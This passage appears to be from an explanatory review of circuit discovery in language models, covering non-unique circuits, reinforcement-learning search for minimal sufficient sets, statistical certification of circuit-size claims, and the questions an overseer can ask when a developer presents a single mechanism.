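*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that one faithful circuit can also combine several mechanisms that handle different examples of the same task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks are similar across examples of a task, but also across different tasks, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary from example to example.

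### Learning to propose the whole family

A large network has too many possible circuits to list. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (Tsui, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a program to propose sets of components. A check accepts or rejects each set, and reinforcement learning makes the program more likely to propose the kinds of sets that earn rewards.

Simple rewards do not lead the program to find every minimal sufficient set. If every sufficient set gets the same reward, there is no penalty for including unnecessary elements. If larger sets get less, the program converges on the smallest set and misses larger minimal ones. Tsui and colleagues prove that no reward that scores each proposal separately can solve this in general.

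The method scores each proposal in a batch by how much less the batch would cover without it. An accepted set covers itself and every larger set that contains it. Suppose a batch for the loan approval contains {credit}, {credit, bank} and {age, purpose}. Together they cover 10 of the 16 possible sets of features. Without {credit} they would cover only 7, so {credit} scores 3 points, and by the same calculation {age, purpose} scores 2. {credit, bank} scores 0, because {credit} already covers everything it covers. Adding {bank} to the batch would raise the coverage to 13, which is every sufficient set. The actual method gives larger sets more weight, so that longer minimal sets score high enough to be kept.

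The researchers tested it on eight logic formulas with 14 variables and an average of 18 minimal sets each.

| Reward | Share of the family found | Accepted proposals that were minimal | Average size of a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0% | 0% | 12.0 |
| Success with a size penalty | 7% | 100% | 2.8 |
| Credit for added coverage | 67% | 76% | 4.0 |

These formulas have only 16,384 subsets of variables, but in one of the tests training used 36,864 checks per formula. Testing every subset would have taken fewer checks and found the whole family. The result therefore shows that the reward works as intended, but not that the method saves effort on small problems.

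The more relevant test used Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 448 attention heads and 28 MLP blocks, on multiple-choice questions in ten exam subjects. To check a circuit, Tsui and colleagues replaced the values of all other components with their values on another question in the same subject. They accepted the circuit if this changed the model's output less than a fifth as much as replacing every component did. The paper gives detailed results for three subjects.

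| Subject | Circuits found | Components in at least one circuit | Components in every circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 | 189 | 7 |
| Second | 10 | 230 | 15 |
| Third | 8 | 136 | 10 |

For the first subject, the typical circuit has 55 components, but only 7 components appear in every circuit the search found. Someone who saw only one circuit would not know that most of its components are missing from at least one other. The 7 shared components may not be necessary either, because the search may have missed a circuit without them.

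The circuits are also only locally minimal. The researchers checked that removing any one component breaks each circuit, but removing several together might not, as in the toy network. When they added random components to working circuits, 83% of the enlarged sets failed the check, although the credit system relies on the assumption that all would pass.

The circuits did much worse on new questions than on the ones used to find them. On a scale where 1 means that a circuit behaves like the full model and 0 means that it does no better than replacing everything, each circuit had to score above 0.8 on the questions used in the search. On new questions the average was 0.38. An ACDC-style search, which returned one circuit per subject, did only slightly better, at 0.42. Some of the variety among the circuits may therefore come from the choice of search questions.

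### What a finite experiment can certify

An overseer may not need the whole family of circuits if she only wants to check a claim such as "some set of three attention heads is enough". In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how many experiments it takes to check such claims. They run a model on two prompts that call for different answers, then copy the outputs of some heads from the second run into the first. A set of heads passes if this switches the model to the second answer in more than 90% of cases. Passing shows that those heads carry the answer when the rest of the model is working normally.

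Researchers tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads in GPT-2 on 2,048 pairs of prompts for the task of choosing between Mary and John. GPT-2 needed three heads. Five models with the same design, differing from one another only in random seed, needed two each. All six models were at least about 99% accurate. The researchers found the same kind of difference in 30 small recurrent networks with perfect accuracy, where ten needed two internal units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

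In each of the six language models, only one set of the smallest size passed. Chen and colleagues found many circuits, but the results are compatible because they used a different test, and because there may also be larger minimal sets (ones that contain no smaller passing set). The sizes also depend on the threshold. The best three heads in GPT-2 succeeded in 90.5% of cases, so a 95% threshold would require a fourth.

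A single passing set certifies that "at most three heads are enough", however many sets exist, but certifying that "no smaller set is enough" requires ruling out every smaller set. Halving the distance between a set and the threshold also roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed. He and colleagues needed about 94,000 interventions to certify the claim for GPT-2's three heads, but only about 400 for a model whose best pair succeeded in 97.5% of cases.

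They then audited seven larger language models, with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and wrote down in advance each claim and how many interventions they expected it to take. They certified 220 of 223 claims that some small set was enough, using between 32 and 45,000 interventions per claim. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of the certified claims. Ruling out each head individually in a model took about a thousand interventions, and ruling out every pair of heads took more than 100,000.

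Each certificate allows a 5% chance of error, so a few of the 220 could be wrong, but every certified set also passed on a fresh sample of prompts. The common shortcut of testing many sets on the same prompts and reporting the best score is much less reliable. With 100 prompts, it accepted 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point, and with 2,000 prompts it still accepted 16%.

### When a developer presents "the" mechanism

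Many demonstrations show that changing a group of neurons changes a model's answer. In an essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, the model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing 18 neurons changed the answer to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons did not. This shows that the group matters, but not that all 18 are necessary or that no other group would have the same effect.

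*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examined these questions in three smaller models, using similar riddles. It tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. Changing four, seven or eight neurons was enough to change the *Lion King* answer, depending on the model. Changing the whole group altered the answer in 28 cases. In 17 of those, changing either of two subsets with no neurons in common was also enough.

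Comparison with random neurons can also be misleading. In another experiment, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for all the questions, and Yavuz found no evidence that they held information about any particular city.

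If a developer presents a circuit as "the" mechanism, an overseer should ask what replaced the components outside it, how close the output had to stay to the full model's, and whether the circuit works on prompts that were not used to find it. The overseer should also ask for a second search that penalises overlap with the first circuit. If this search finds another circuit, testing both on the same new examples can show whether they differ in behaviour as well as in connections. If it finds none, that is some evidence that the first circuit is unique, but not proof.

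If the developer makes a claim about a circuit's size, she should ask whether the developer ruled out smaller circuits or only found one that worked. If the developer says that removing a circuit has removed a dangerous behaviour, she should ask for a new search of the modified model for other circuits that produce it.

In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss.
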